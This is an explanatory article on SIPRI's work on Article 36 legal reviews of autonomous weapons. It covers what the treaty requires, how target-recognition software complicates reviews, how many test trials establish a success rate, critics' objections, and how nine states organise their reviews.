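# SIPRI's work on Article 36 legal reviews of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons

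## What Article 36 requires of states

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. Lawyers call this check a legal review. When diplomats wrote the article, a person chose the target of every weapon except mines and a few other devices. Since 2015 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, has examined how states can review weapons whose software chooses the target.

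SIPRI's work began with *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin 2015), which followed an expert seminar in Stockholm. States had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Few of them supported a ban, but they generally agreed that nobody should use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the law, and several delegations pointed to Article 36 as an existing safeguard. But SIPRI knew of fewer than 20 states with a formal review mechanism, and Boulanin thought that even those would find software hard to test. In December 2017, he and his colleague Maaike Verbruggen published two follow-ups. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* described how nine states conduct their reviews, and *Article 36 Reviews* covered cyberwarfare, artificial intelligence, robotics and human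 enhancement.

### The terms of the duty

The duty applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of new weapons, means of warfare and methods of warfare. The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds that state, would prohibit their use "in some or all circumstances".

The four stages run from early research to entry into service. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby 2006) is the standard commentary on what they involve. It was written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes international humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflicts are fought and who must be spared. Lawand, Coupland and Herby advise a state that develops weapons to begin its review at the design stage, and a state that buys them to make its own assessment before it signs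 the contract, whatever the manufacturer or another government has concluded. "New" means new to the state in question, so an old design bought for the first time counts. A modified weapon also counts if the change is significant. For example, according to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, making a drone lighter to save fuel does not require a new review, but rewriting defensive cyber software so that it pursues an enemy into the enemy's own networks does.

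The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare". Boulanin and Verbruggen's compendium reproduces definitions from Germany's defence ministry. A weapon is an object designed or suitable to kill or injure people, to reduce their ability to attack or defend, or to damage or destroy things. A means of warfare is an object other than a weapon that directly influences the ability to attack or defend. Boulanin gives the example of a surveillance system that collects and processes information for targeting. A method of warfare is a plan, concept or doctrine for how a force intends to use its equipment. Examples include high-altitude bombing and, according to Buchan, attacking with a swarm of drones.

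Other states set the scope of their reviews differently. Germany holds that the Protocol's new rules cover only conventional weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told SIPRI that its policy does not specifically require reviews of methods of warfare, although a lawyer reviewing a weapon would often consider any new method proposed for it. Later, once armies had software that only recommends targets, it became a serious question whether such software is a means of warfare.

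### The steps of a legal review

The reviewer first checks whether specific rules ban or restrict the weapon. Some treaties ban types of weapons outright, including biological and chemical weapons, blinding lasers, and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Others restrict the use of certain weapons, such as incendiary weapons and naval mines. The reviewer must also consider customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states acting out of a sense of legal obligation. A weapon that falls under an absolute ban fails the review at this stage.

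Most weapons fall under no such ban, so the reviewer applies general rules that cover all weapons. One forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Lawand and colleagues say the reviewer should weigh medical evidence (the size of the wound, the likely death rate, any disfigurement specific to the design) against the weapon's military purpose. Another rule forbids indiscriminate weapons, which are those that a force cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects it cannot limit as required by law. A weapon also fails the review if its makers intend it, or can expect it, to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

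It is less clear how much further the reviewer must look. Boulanin reports that Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom see value in considering human rights law because military personnel sometimes do police work, for instance on peacekeeping missions. Sweden and the United Kingdom also try to anticipate changes in the law, which Article 36 does not require. They do this mainly to avoid wasting money on a weapon that is banned soon after they buy it.

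### The Martens Clause

The last step concerns the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties since 1899. Where no agreement covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about what a reviewer should do with it.

On one view, the Martens Clause is a test that a weapon can fail. Lawand and colleagues argue that a weapon is contrary to the clause if existing rules do not cover it and the weapon in itself contravenes the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. They cite the International Court of Justice, which in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. That remark does not settle whether the clause is a separate test, because a clause can also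 be effective as a guide to reading other rules. The general rules also apply to every weapon, so it is not obvious when a reviewer would find a gap that makes the clause applicable.

Buchan, by contrast, finds no support in state practice for a free-standing test and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting the rest of international humanitarian law. The United States told the 2015 Geneva meeting that the clause is not a rule that prohibits any particular weapon. Belgium's practice lies between the two views. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its review commission keeps the clause in mind but does not consider it separately.

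The disagreement hardly matters for a new rifle, but it matters a good deal for a machine that decides whom to kill, because many people would object to such a machine even if it were proven to hit only lawful targets. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, has argued that any review of a fully autonomous weapon should recognise that many people find these weapons unacceptable under the clause. Others cited by Boulanin would judge each weapon on its own facts. Buchan concedes that the free-standing reading would severely constrain weapons that target individuals autonomously, so a good part of the case for prohibiting them under existing law depends on a clause whose force is in doubt.

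### Expected use and conditions of use

A reviewer judges a weapon by its normal or expected use. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, on which Lawand and colleagues rely, states need not foresee every possible misuse, because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. An accurate rifle, for example, does not become an unlawful weapon because a soldier commits a crime by firing it at a crowd.

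This division of labour works for a rifle because the soldier picks the target. Boulanin observes that the lawful use of an automated weapon depends primarily on whether the system itself functions in accordance with the rules of targeting. Errors that a reviewer could once leave to the training and discipline of troops can now come from the equipment, so the reviewer has to assess them in advance.

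Because Article 36 asks whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it subject to conditions of use, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. The reviewer can also ask for design changes before giving approval. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The sensible decision is to approve it only for use in those favourable conditions. The Dutch authorities told SIPRI that they had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions.

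### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules on attacks cause most of the difficulty with autonomous weapons. Commanders normally apply them in the field, based on the facts available at the time, but Boulanin argues that a review of an autonomous weapon should consider whether the system can comply with the rules.

Distinction requires an attacker to strike only lawful targets. Buchan borrows an example from the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, in which a soldier fires blindly into a wood because the trees rustled. Her attack is probably indiscriminate, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from that wood. Whether the same shot is indiscriminate therefore depends on what she knows.

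The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Killing a low-ranking fighter at home in a crowded apartment block might well break the rule, though the anticipated advantage would be greater if the target were a senior commander. No formula exists for weighing military advantage against civilian lives, so applying the rule requires judgement.

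Those who plan an attack must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose their means and timing to reduce civilian harm even where that harm would not be excessive. In the apartment example, they might wait until the neighbours have left or use a smaller bomb.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

States meeting in Geneva could not agree whether the weapons under discussion existed. Boulanin attributed much of this disagreement to differing definitions, which he compared.

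The ICRC defined an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, where selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. A 2012 Pentagon directive similarly covered weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human input. It expressly included systems that a human supervises and can override. A British doctrine note of 2011 defined autonomy much more narrowly. Under that definition, an autonomous system would in effect be self-aware and would understand a situation as well as a human does, while anything that logically follows a set of rules or instructions was "automated".

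No autonomous weapon existed in 2015 under the British definition, but Boulanin concluded that a number of existing systems could qualify under the other two. States and campaigners disagreed, for example, over whether Phalanx, an American ship-mounted gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that needs no guidance from its operator after launch, qualified. A ban that used the ICRC's definition instead of the British one might have covered missile defences that navies had relied on for decades.

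Whether a weapon is labelled autonomous matters much less for a legal review, because Article 36 covers every new weapon. Boulanin thought a definition of autonomy was useful mainly where a state has a special policy on it, as the United States does, and its reviewers need to know when that policy applies. Otherwise he followed the ICRC and considered whether a military can lawfully automate individual functions, such as tracking a target or releasing a weapon.

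### Who must conduct reviews

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are parties to Additional Protocol I. The *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), a series from West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, notes that Russia and Ukraine are both parties. The United States and Israel are not parties, so whether they have the same duty depends on customary law.

One argument that the duty to review weapons binds all states starts from good faith. A state may not use unlawful weapons, so it has to find out which weapons are unlawful. Lawand and colleagues conclude from this that the duty "arguably" applies to all states. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) states more bluntly that Article 36 only codified an existing customary duty to implement the law in good faith. The argument gives a careful government a reason to review its weapons, but it does not show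 that governments do so believing that the law requires it. A rule of customary law depends on that belief as well as on state practice.

The evidence on both counts is poor. Buchan compares the 170-odd parties with the fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews, which suggests that most parties neglect even the duty they signed up to. The two non-parties known to conduct reviews, Israel and the United States, avoid calling them an obligation. Israel describes them as the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare. The United States has a long record of reviews. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, army lawyers reviewed new armour-piercing ammunition in the First World War and found it lawful. But the United States conducts its reviews as a matter of policy, and in the same reply to SIPRI, which the Lieber Institute quotes, it called them a best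 practice that customary law does not require.

Buchan proposes a narrower legal basis for weapon reviews. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which also reflects custom, obliges states to respect and ensure respect for international humanitarian law, and he thinks a state cannot do that without reviewing a weapon before fielding it. This duty would begin later than Article 36, which applies from the study stage, and would not cover other branches of law, such as human rights law. His argument is more plausible than the claim that Article 36 as a whole is customary law. The practical difference is modest as long as the United States keeps reviewing its weapons, but it does so under its own policy, which it can withdraw at any time.

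The treaty prescribes no review procedure, even for parties. Some practitioners approve of this. Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army for many years, thought that having a review programme mattered more than its form, and the British military lawyer Justin McClelland feared that a uniform model would stop states from fitting reviews into their own procurement systems. Lawand and colleagues advise states to start reviews early, involve doctors and engineers as well as lawyers, and give the reviewer power to order tests. They also maintain that a finding of illegality should halt the purchase as a matter of law, whatever the reviewer's formal rank.

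No international body checks the results of Article 36 reviews. The Protocol obliges parties to tell one another about their review procedures, but not the findings, and Buchan notes that states usually keep the reviews confidential for national security reasons. This adds to doubts about how rigorous the reviews are, or whether some states conduct them at all. However, Lawand and colleagues reported in 2006 that most US review reports were unclassified and open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

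## 2015: how autonomy complicates a legal review

On 29–30 September 2015, SIPRI held a seminar in Stockholm for representatives of France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States to compare their experience of legal reviews. Germany's foreign ministry funded the seminar. Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it.

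Boulanin published the conclusions that November. He took sole responsibility for them and cautioned that the participants and the German ministry did not necessarily share them. The paper is therefore not an agreed statement by the six governments, and readers cannot tell which government supplied a given point. Because all six states have arms industries, the seminar is a poor guide to the difficulties of states that have none. SIPRI launched the paper in Geneva on the day the CCW states were due to decide whether to hold more formal talks on autonomous weapons.

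### When software picks the target

Boulanin argues that the reviewer has to find out whether an automated weapon's target recognition is accurate and reliable where the armed forces will use it, because the weapon's lawful use depends mainly on the system and not, as with a rifle, on the user.

An anti-vehicle mine shows why the place of use matters. It detects its target by weight, and its designers might set it to explode under a load of 150 kg so that a person on foot does not set it off. But *New capabilities in warfare* (Backstrom and Henderson, 2012) cites research in which a 30 kg eight-year-old boy running downhill exerted a force equivalent to 146 kg, and a 40 kg nine-year-old girl exerted 167 kg. The mine would kill the girl while working as its designers specified. On a road that only military vehicles use, the same setting might not endanger children.

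In 2015 Boulanin considered automated target recognition rudimentary. Weapons could pick out simple objects, such as tanks and radars, and armed forces mostly used them in remote and predictable places. Shells with built-in sensors, such as Sweden's Bonus, recognised objects only by their geometry. An automated sentry gun could not tell a combatant from a civilian. LOCAAS, an American design for a munition that circles an area in search of targets, was more selective, but the example Backstrom and Henderson give is still a choice between two kinds of military vehicle. They say it might detect a tank, pass over it as a low priority and keep looking for a mobile missile launcher.

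Boulanin thought that no weapon of the time could assess a situation well enough to weigh military advantage against harm to civilians, and that it was debatable whether any ever would. He concluded that commanders had to keep supervising the targeting process. Following the ICRC, he regarded the existing systems as lawful only in certain circumstances, usually in uncluttered surroundings where there were unlikely to be civilians.

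Human supervision can fail because of automation bias. When a computer finds a target and presents it to an operator, the operator may come to accept the computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Even a conscientious person may then approve an attack on the wrong target. Boulanin wanted reviewers to establish what part the operator actually plays, since a weapon that waits for a command differs from one that attacks unless somebody intervenes. Backstrom and Henderson would tolerate more false alarms from a recognition system if a person independently checks each target, but an operator who has learned to trust the system may no longer be checking independently.

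Many people at the Geneva talks had begun to speak of "meaningful human control", a phrase coined by Article 36, a British non-governmental group named after the treaty article. Boulanin wrote that people generally accepted the need for such control over the decision to attack, or at least for an appropriate level of human judgement, but he did not say how much control was enough.

A weapon can also escape its operators' control through a programming error or a cyberattack. If the flight controls of a circling munition fail, it may crash in a town and kill people, even if its target recognition is good. More complex code leaves more room for mistakes and gives an enemy more weaknesses to exploit. States also have a military reason to care about these weaknesses, because an enemy who takes control of a weapon can turn it against its owner.

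Boulanin worried that autonomous weapons could behave unpredictably even when they had not malfunctioned. Software relies on its programmers' assumptions about the world, and if these omit something that happens on the battlefield, the weapon may respond in a way nobody expected. He thought the risk would grow as the systems and their surroundings became more complex. If such a response killed civilians, it would be unclear whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander was criminally responsible, and possibly nobody would be. Critics of autonomous weapons often raise this "responsibility gap".

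### The checklist

Boulanin turned these concerns into three groups of questions for a reviewer:

1. Can the weapon comply with international law in its normal and planned conditions of use? The reviewer applies the general rules on weapons and, if the system can select and fire at targets autonomously, asks whether it can comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. If it cannot, what restrictions would make its use lawful? If it can, how far does automation improve on existing weapons?
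2. If the weapon can select and fire at targets autonomously, could its use violate the target's right to life or dignity, offend against the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, or create a responsibility gap?
3. Is future law likely to prohibit or restrict the weapon?

The answers may lead the reviewer to attach conditions of use to the weapon.

The checklist includes the possible benefits of automation. A reviewer should know, for example, if a guided weapon recognises tanks more accurately than a tired gunner does. Trials on a firing range cannot answer the questions about dignity, conscience and responsibility. It is also unclear what a reviewer should do on finding a responsibility gap. Article 36 requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a weapon, and Boulanin names no rule that prohibits a weapon because its errors would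 be hard to blame on anyone.

The right to life matters most when soldiers do police work. The law then allows force only where necessary, so an autonomous weapon would have to assess how far someone's life is at risk and choose an alternative to killing, such as negotiation or capture, where one exists. A system that could lawfully destroy a tank in battle might not meet that standard.

### What tests should establish

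According to Boulanin, a reviewer working through the checklist needs the manufacturer's documentation, the armed forces' account of how they intend to use the weapon, and reports of independent operational, medical and technical tests.

Testing and evaluation should establish whether the makers have programmed the weapon to respect the law, whether it works reliably in normal conditions, and whether its effects comply with the general rules on weapons. The tests should also measure how likely its functions are to fail, check its safeguards against failure and tampering, and show whether the consequences of accidental misuse, malfunction or cyberattack are foreseeable. Boulanin is more specific about human control here than elsewhere in the paper, saying that trained operators should be able to understand the system, receive traceable feedback on its status, switch functions on and off, and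 override its decisions.

These aims mix measurements with legal judgements. An engineer can estimate how often a sensor fails, but somebody else has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Backstrom and Henderson suggest that lawyers join the testing process early and turn their concerns into requirements that engineers can measure. For example, "the weapon must respect distinction" could become a limit on how often the weapon may select a bus or an ambulance at a stated distance and in stated weather.

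### Why testing is hard

Engineers must test the hardware, chiefly the sensors, separately from the software, and then test the whole system. Many weapons also rely on satellites or ground radar, so testers may have to work through many scenarios in which one of these fails. It can be hard to tell who is responsible for how the systems perform together. Backstrom and Henderson quote an American advisory board, which found that no single programme manager was responsible for the performance of such linked systems.

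The software may contain millions of lines of code. A legal reviewer who receives it at the end of development probably cannot check it all, and Boulanin notes that a dedicated team of engineers sometimes has to test the code while others are still writing it. Rapid changes in technology also make it difficult to set universal standards, so testers have to keep revising their methods.

Boulanin believed in 2015 that nobody had found a reliable way to test complex systems that adapt to their surroundings. He relied partly on the US Air Force's chief scientist, whose office had concluded a few years earlier that engineers could build highly autonomous systems but could not certify them. In a passage that Backstrom and Henderson quote at greater length, the office explained that an adaptive system can meet so many different inputs that testers can try only an insignificant fraction of them.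 The Air Force also feared that adversaries would gain an advantage by fielding such systems without certifying them. That prospect gives other states a motive to lower their own standards.

Boulanin thought cost was perhaps the most fundamental obstacle, especially for states that buy weapons off the shelf. One remedy is to let the manufacturer run the tests under agreed conditions. The United States does this and sends a military adviser to check that they meet the agreed standard. Computer simulation can also cover many operational scenarios cheaply.

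A state that relies on simulation has to show that the simulator resembles the real world. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example of a self-driving car that has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The simulator fails the paper's test, which requires 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates lie within two percentage points of each other. The paper adds that when failures are very rare, a small real-world sample will usually contain none, so it cannot expose a simulator that is too optimistic. In target recognition, according to Backstrom and Henderson, a 2008 US advisory report found that systems which worked in the laboratory proved unreliable on real data.

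Secrecy makes cooperation difficult. States may not want to disclose technical details of their weapons and may withhold test results to avoid liability. Boulanin expected the code of autonomous weapons to remain highly classified. Even a buyer may learn too little about a weapon, because the manufacturer can refuse to disclose how its encrypted software works.

### How many trials are enough?

Boulanin asks whether a weapon must recognise the correct target 100 per cent of the time or whether 80 per cent is good enough. He answers that it depends on the weapon's intended use and effect, the type of target and the environment.

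His discussion conflates how closely sensor data match a stored profile of a target with how often the weapon identifies targets correctly. Backstrom and Henderson distinguish the two, and their percentages describe only the match. Suppose experience has shown that a 90 per cent match reliably confirms an enemy vehicle, and the sensors now report a match of 81 per cent. If the designers still require 90 per cent, the weapon will attack fewer wrong objects but miss more real targets. Only trials can establish how often its identifications are correct.

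A single success rate also doesn't show what kind of mistake the weapon makes. Missing a tank is a military failure, while mistaking a bus for a tank endangers civilians. Suppose a weapon mistakes only 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and searches an area that contains 1,000 civilian vehicles and ten tanks. It will select about ten civilian vehicles, as many as there are tanks. Backstrom and Henderson similarly point out that even very improbable errors will sometimes occur in systems that process millions of observations.

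Once a state has chosen a success rate, it still has to show that the weapon achieves it. The following calculation is this reference's own. Let *p* be the lowest acceptable share of correct recognitions, and let *n* be the number of trials, all of which the weapon must pass. If its true success rate were only *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the testers want that chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

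*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(*p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The inequality changes direction because ln(*p*) is negative. Jose (2023) gives the same formula, which is usually called the success run theorem in quality control. For *p* = 0.8 the result is 13.4, so the testers need 14 trials. If they allow one error, they need more trials to reach the same confidence.

| Lowest acceptable success rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed if one error is allowed |
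|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 14 | 22 |
| 95 per cent | 59 | 93 |
| 99 per cent | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9 per cent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

No number of trials can prove a success rate of 100 per cent. The formula would require dividing by zero, since ln(1) = 0, and the next trial might always be the first failure. Even a good weapon can fail the test, because one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in 299 trials. Before they start, testers should therefore decide how many errors to allow, or they will be tempted to excuse the first one.

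If a budget covers only 100 trials, testing cannot establish that a weapon is 99 per cent reliable, even if it passes every one. Backstrom and Henderson warn that cutting tests to fit a budget may produce misleading results, and they recommend limiting the weapon's approved uses until field use provides the missing evidence. One way to gather that evidence is to have a person approve every shot at first, then compare the weapon's choices with what was actually there.

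The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the success rate stays constant. Fourteen pictures of one tank from the same angle are closer to one trial than to fourteen. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Zhao and colleagues note that a software update or a change of environment can also invalidate these assumptions.

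The trials must also resemble real use. Passing 299 trials against tanks in an open desert gives little reason to trust a weapon in a wooded suburb. Surroundings affect even much simpler equipment, and Ethik und Militär's *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* gives the example of a rifle that jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. If the tests contain too many easy cases, engineers can sometimes correct for this by weighting each class of case to match its share in real use, a method described in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). But weighting can't make up for a class that the testers left out. A good average can also hide poor performance on particular groups of people. SIPRI later studied this problem, and the ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) reports its finding that biased systems could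 treat civilians as threats or fail to register them.

### Best practice and the case for sharing

Boulanin offers five elements of best practice. States should begin a review as early as the study phase, tie it to a key decision in the purchase, continue it until the weapon is in use, and keep a written record so that nobody overlooks the restrictions. They should bring in operational, medical and technical experts. They should give military lawyers some technical training and teach engineers what the law requires. They should examine evidence from manufacturers and users and carry out tests, perhaps sharing the cost within military alliances. Where automation supports targeting, they should assess how well it performs and restrict its use accordingly.

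The advice to start early and consult widely repeats what Lawand, Coupland and Herby told states in 2006. The advice to train lawyers and engineers and to restrict automated targeting addresses software more directly. Boulanin suggests limits on how long the weapon operates, where it operates, and whether it may attack people or only equipment. These limits serve a statistical purpose as well as a legal one, because they can keep the weapon in conditions where its test results hold.

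None of this helps where a state conducts no reviews. Boulanin suspected that some governments did not know of the duty, that others lacked money or expertise, and that some trusted the country that sold them the weapon to have checked it. He urged states to describe their review procedures to one another within the CCW, without disclosing their findings on individual weapons. At the launch, he said that this openness could become "a virtuous circle" in which states would demonstrate their commitment to the law, newcomers would have examples to learn from, and common guidance might follow. He did not want a single model, and he worried that guidelines that were hard to meet might discourage poorer states from starting reviews.

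This is a sensible way to help a government set up a review office. It would help less with testing, which Boulanin considered the main difficulty with autonomous weapons. A reviewer cannot learn from a description of another state's committee whether a weapon can tell a bus from a tank. That requires test methods and results, which Boulanin expected states to be most reluctant to share. Cooperation within alliances might overcome some of that reluctance, but it would leave out states that buy weapons and belong to no alliance.

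## 2016 to 2018: critics, national procedures and a wider set of technologies

By 2016 several governments in the Geneva talks were presenting legal reviews as an answer to concerns about autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom had described reviews as a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". That April the organisation Article 36, which wants a treaty banning weapons that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks, told delegates in a briefing paper that this was a mistake. It supported better reviews of all weapons and asked the CCW to discuss them separately, but it did not think secret national checks could settle what the law should allow.

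### The objection to relying on reviews

Only a state that is thinking of acquiring an autonomous weapon would review it. That state would not have to publish the result, or even disclose that it had carried out a review, and other governments would have no formal way to object. The organisation expected autonomous weapons to change the nature of warfare for everyone, so it wanted states to decide about them together.

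It also argued that reviewers had no agreed rule to apply, because they compare weapons with existing law, which did not specify how much human control an attack requires. Two competent reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. The organisation expected many reviewers to be permissive, since states had tended to read the duty narrowly and to look mainly for explicit prohibitions. Boulanin had recommended in 2015 that states describe their review procedures to one another, but this would not solve the problem, because states can follow the same procedure and still disagree about how much control is required.

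States also review weapons one at a time. The organisation worried that each approval would set a precedent for the next, and that small teams, mostly lawyers, would end up deciding questions that politicians should decide. It added that there was little evidence that reviews had ever stopped a problematic weapon. However, states keep most reviews secret, so there would be little evidence whether or not reviews had stopped such weapons.

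The organisation did have ideas for improving reviews. With Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it was studying how regulators in Britain and the European Union handle police weapons, nuclear power, medicines and pesticides. The early findings supported independent enforcement, clear political accountability, and a fresh review whenever new evidence of harm emerged. The organisation feared that states would neglect these reforms if they discussed reviews only in relation to autonomous weapons.

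Supporters of reviews could reply that parties to the Protocol already have to conduct them, while a new treaty might take years or never arrive. The organisation did not dispute this duty but questioned whether it was enough. Australia thought existing law was sufficient. According to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), it submitted a working paper on its review process in 2018 as part of an effort to show that international humanitarian law can regulate current and envisaged weapons. But a duty to check weapons against the law does not show that the law is adequate. The ICRC welcomed the attention to reviews but told states that they could not leave the role of humans in the use of force "solely" to reviews. States had mostly offered to share their procedures, but the ICRC suggested that they share their experience of reviewing existing weapons with autonomous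 functions, which could help them agree on limits.

The organisation's weakest argument was that relying on reviews leaves a state free to develop autonomous weapons until it decides to conduct a review. Article 36 applies from the study stage, so a state party that waits until it is ready to buy has already broken the treaty. Nobody enforces that obligation, but a ban would need enforcement too.

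### A human-control rule for reviewers

In November 2017 the organisation Article 36, in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), proposed combining the two approaches. States would accept a new legal duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, and national reviewers would check each weapon against that duty.

Much of the check would concern the weapon's "target profile", meaning the sensor data it treats as the sign of a target. An anti-vehicle mine's profile is a certain weight, which a running child may match. The reviewer would ask what besides the intended targets fits the profile, and whether a commander can know enough about the place and period in which the weapon will use force. The reviewer would also ask whether the commander can switch the weapon off or change its settings, and who is responsible for its technical performance. The answers affect one another, so a weapon with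 a broad target profile might be acceptable only in a small area and for a short time, while one with a narrow profile could be used over a larger area or for longer.

The organisation also proposed reading "new" broadly. For example, it wanted states to review the whole system again if an armed drone that a person controls directly were reconfigured to take its targeting instructions from a separate computer, even though the aircraft was the same. It wanted the same for software changes that affect human control, and warned that machine learning could make a system's analysis unstable.

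Many of these questions resemble those Boulanin asked in 2015, but the legal duty is new. Without it, a reviewer who finds too little human control may have no rule to cite. However, the organisation acknowledged that its questions do not clearly distinguish sufficient from insufficient control. National reviewers would decide how much is enough, mostly in secret, so much of the inconsistency the organisation had complained about in 2016 would remain unless the treaty also set some fixed limits.

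### SIPRI's 2017 conference and report

On 20–21 September 2017, SIPRI held a conference in partnership with the Swedish and Dutch foreign ministries and Canada's defence department. It brought together 75 experts from governments and civil society, including people who conduct reviews, legal advisers, diplomats, scholars and campaigners. The conference covered cyber technologies, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human enhancement, which is the use of technology to improve soldiers' physical or mental abilities. It was meant to help reviewers learn about these technologies, encourage states to share information, and find practical ways to strengthen compliance with Article 36.

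In 2015 Boulanin left cyber technologies aside, while noting that they raised similar questions to autonomy. The December 2017 report that followed the conference covered the subjects together. Boulanin and Verbruggen acknowledged that the three fields differed technically and operationally, and that some of the technology was mature and some still experimental. They grouped them because all three could change how armed forces apply force and make critical decisions, and because they raise similar difficulties for a legal review.

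The fields plausibly share the difficulty of deciding whether there is anything to review. Malware, a targeting program and a drug that keeps pilots awake do not look like weapons. All three might count as means of warfare under Germany's broad definition. The US Army's definition of a weapon system covers only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which would seem to leave out the drug and perhaps the targeting program. The US Navy includes components that a weapon needs to operate, so its lawyers might review a program that the Army's would not. Grouping the fields together is less helpful once a review begins, since a drug requires medical trials and a program requires software tests.

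For artificial intelligence and robotics, Boulanin and Verbruggen could draw on *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a year-long study they had published that November. According to SIPRI's summary, weapons had been able to acquire targets autonomously since the 1970s, but their performance fell rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that people still had to interpret tactical information and decide on targets. They expected autonomy to change what people do in war without replacing them, and wanted the Geneva talks to concentrate on how autonomy affected human control. The finding about clutter and weather gives reviewers a reason to ask for test results from the worst conditions in which the armed forces plan to use a weapon.

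A reviewer needs some technical knowledge to ask for the right results. Boulanin had already recommended technical training for military lawyers, and in 2017 he argued that engineers, including civilian roboticists, should take a larger part in the Geneva talks because machine learning was causing confusion there. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* recommends training lawyers in the specific systems they are examining. This seems right, because a general course on machine learning will not teach a lawyer which vehicles a particular missile's software has learned to recognise.

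### How nine states conduct reviews

SIPRI also sent governments a questionnaire about their procedures. Boulanin and Verbruggen published the results from nine states as a compendium. They hoped it would build confidence, give states a factual basis for discussing best practice, and provide models for states without a procedure. The table summarizes the compendium's descriptions.

| State | Who reviews | Effect of the finding | Law beyond international humanitarian law | Who tests | What reopens a review |
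|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Commission of six, set up in 2002 | Advisory, usually followed | Human rights law, especially the right to life | Manufacturer supplies data; commission may run its own tests | New information |
| Germany | Defence ministry steering group, set up in 2015 | Binding unless overruled | Not specified | Tests throughout procurement, which a project team supervises | Significant modification |
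| Netherlands | Commission set up in 1978, with a working group | Minister's decision binds the armed forces | All relevant law, including some human rights law | Armed forces, manufacturer or an outside institute | A request, the commission's initiative or a set date |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Binding | Other treaties; likely changes in the law of armed conflict | Mainly the acquisition team | No procedure for review or appeal |
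| Norway | Committee under the Chief of Defence | Advisory, carries significant weight | All binding law, and rules soon to enter into force | Not described | Changed circumstances or new legal obligations |
| Sweden | Independent delegation, set up in 1974 | Not legally binding; open to appeal | Human rights and disarmament law | Authority that requests the review | Modification |
| Switzerland | Law of Armed Conflict Section of the defence ministry | Purchase requires a positive finding | Human rights law, for police use | Manufacturer supplies data; state tests if necessary | Changed performance or use |
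| United Kingdom | Military lawyers from the three services | Formal written advice | Applicable human rights law | Manufacturer and armed forces supply data; ministry may test | Modification for a different use |
| United States | Authorised lawyers in each service | No purchase unless legal requirements are met | Arms control and domestic law; human rights law not usually | Independent test agency in each military department | Modification, depending on its extent |

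Belgium and the Netherlands both use commissions but give them different powers. Belgium's commission advises the Chief of Defence, who does not have to follow its advice. In the Netherlands, the Chief of Defence chairs the commission, and once the minister approves its opinion, the decision binds all the armed forces. The Dutch attach conditions to nearly every approval and write them into operating instructions or orders. They also warn the requesting service early if a weapon is likely to be rejected, so that the service can withdraw the request or propose something else. This could be one reason outsiders see little evidence of reviews stopping weapons, though they cannot count the withdrawn requests.

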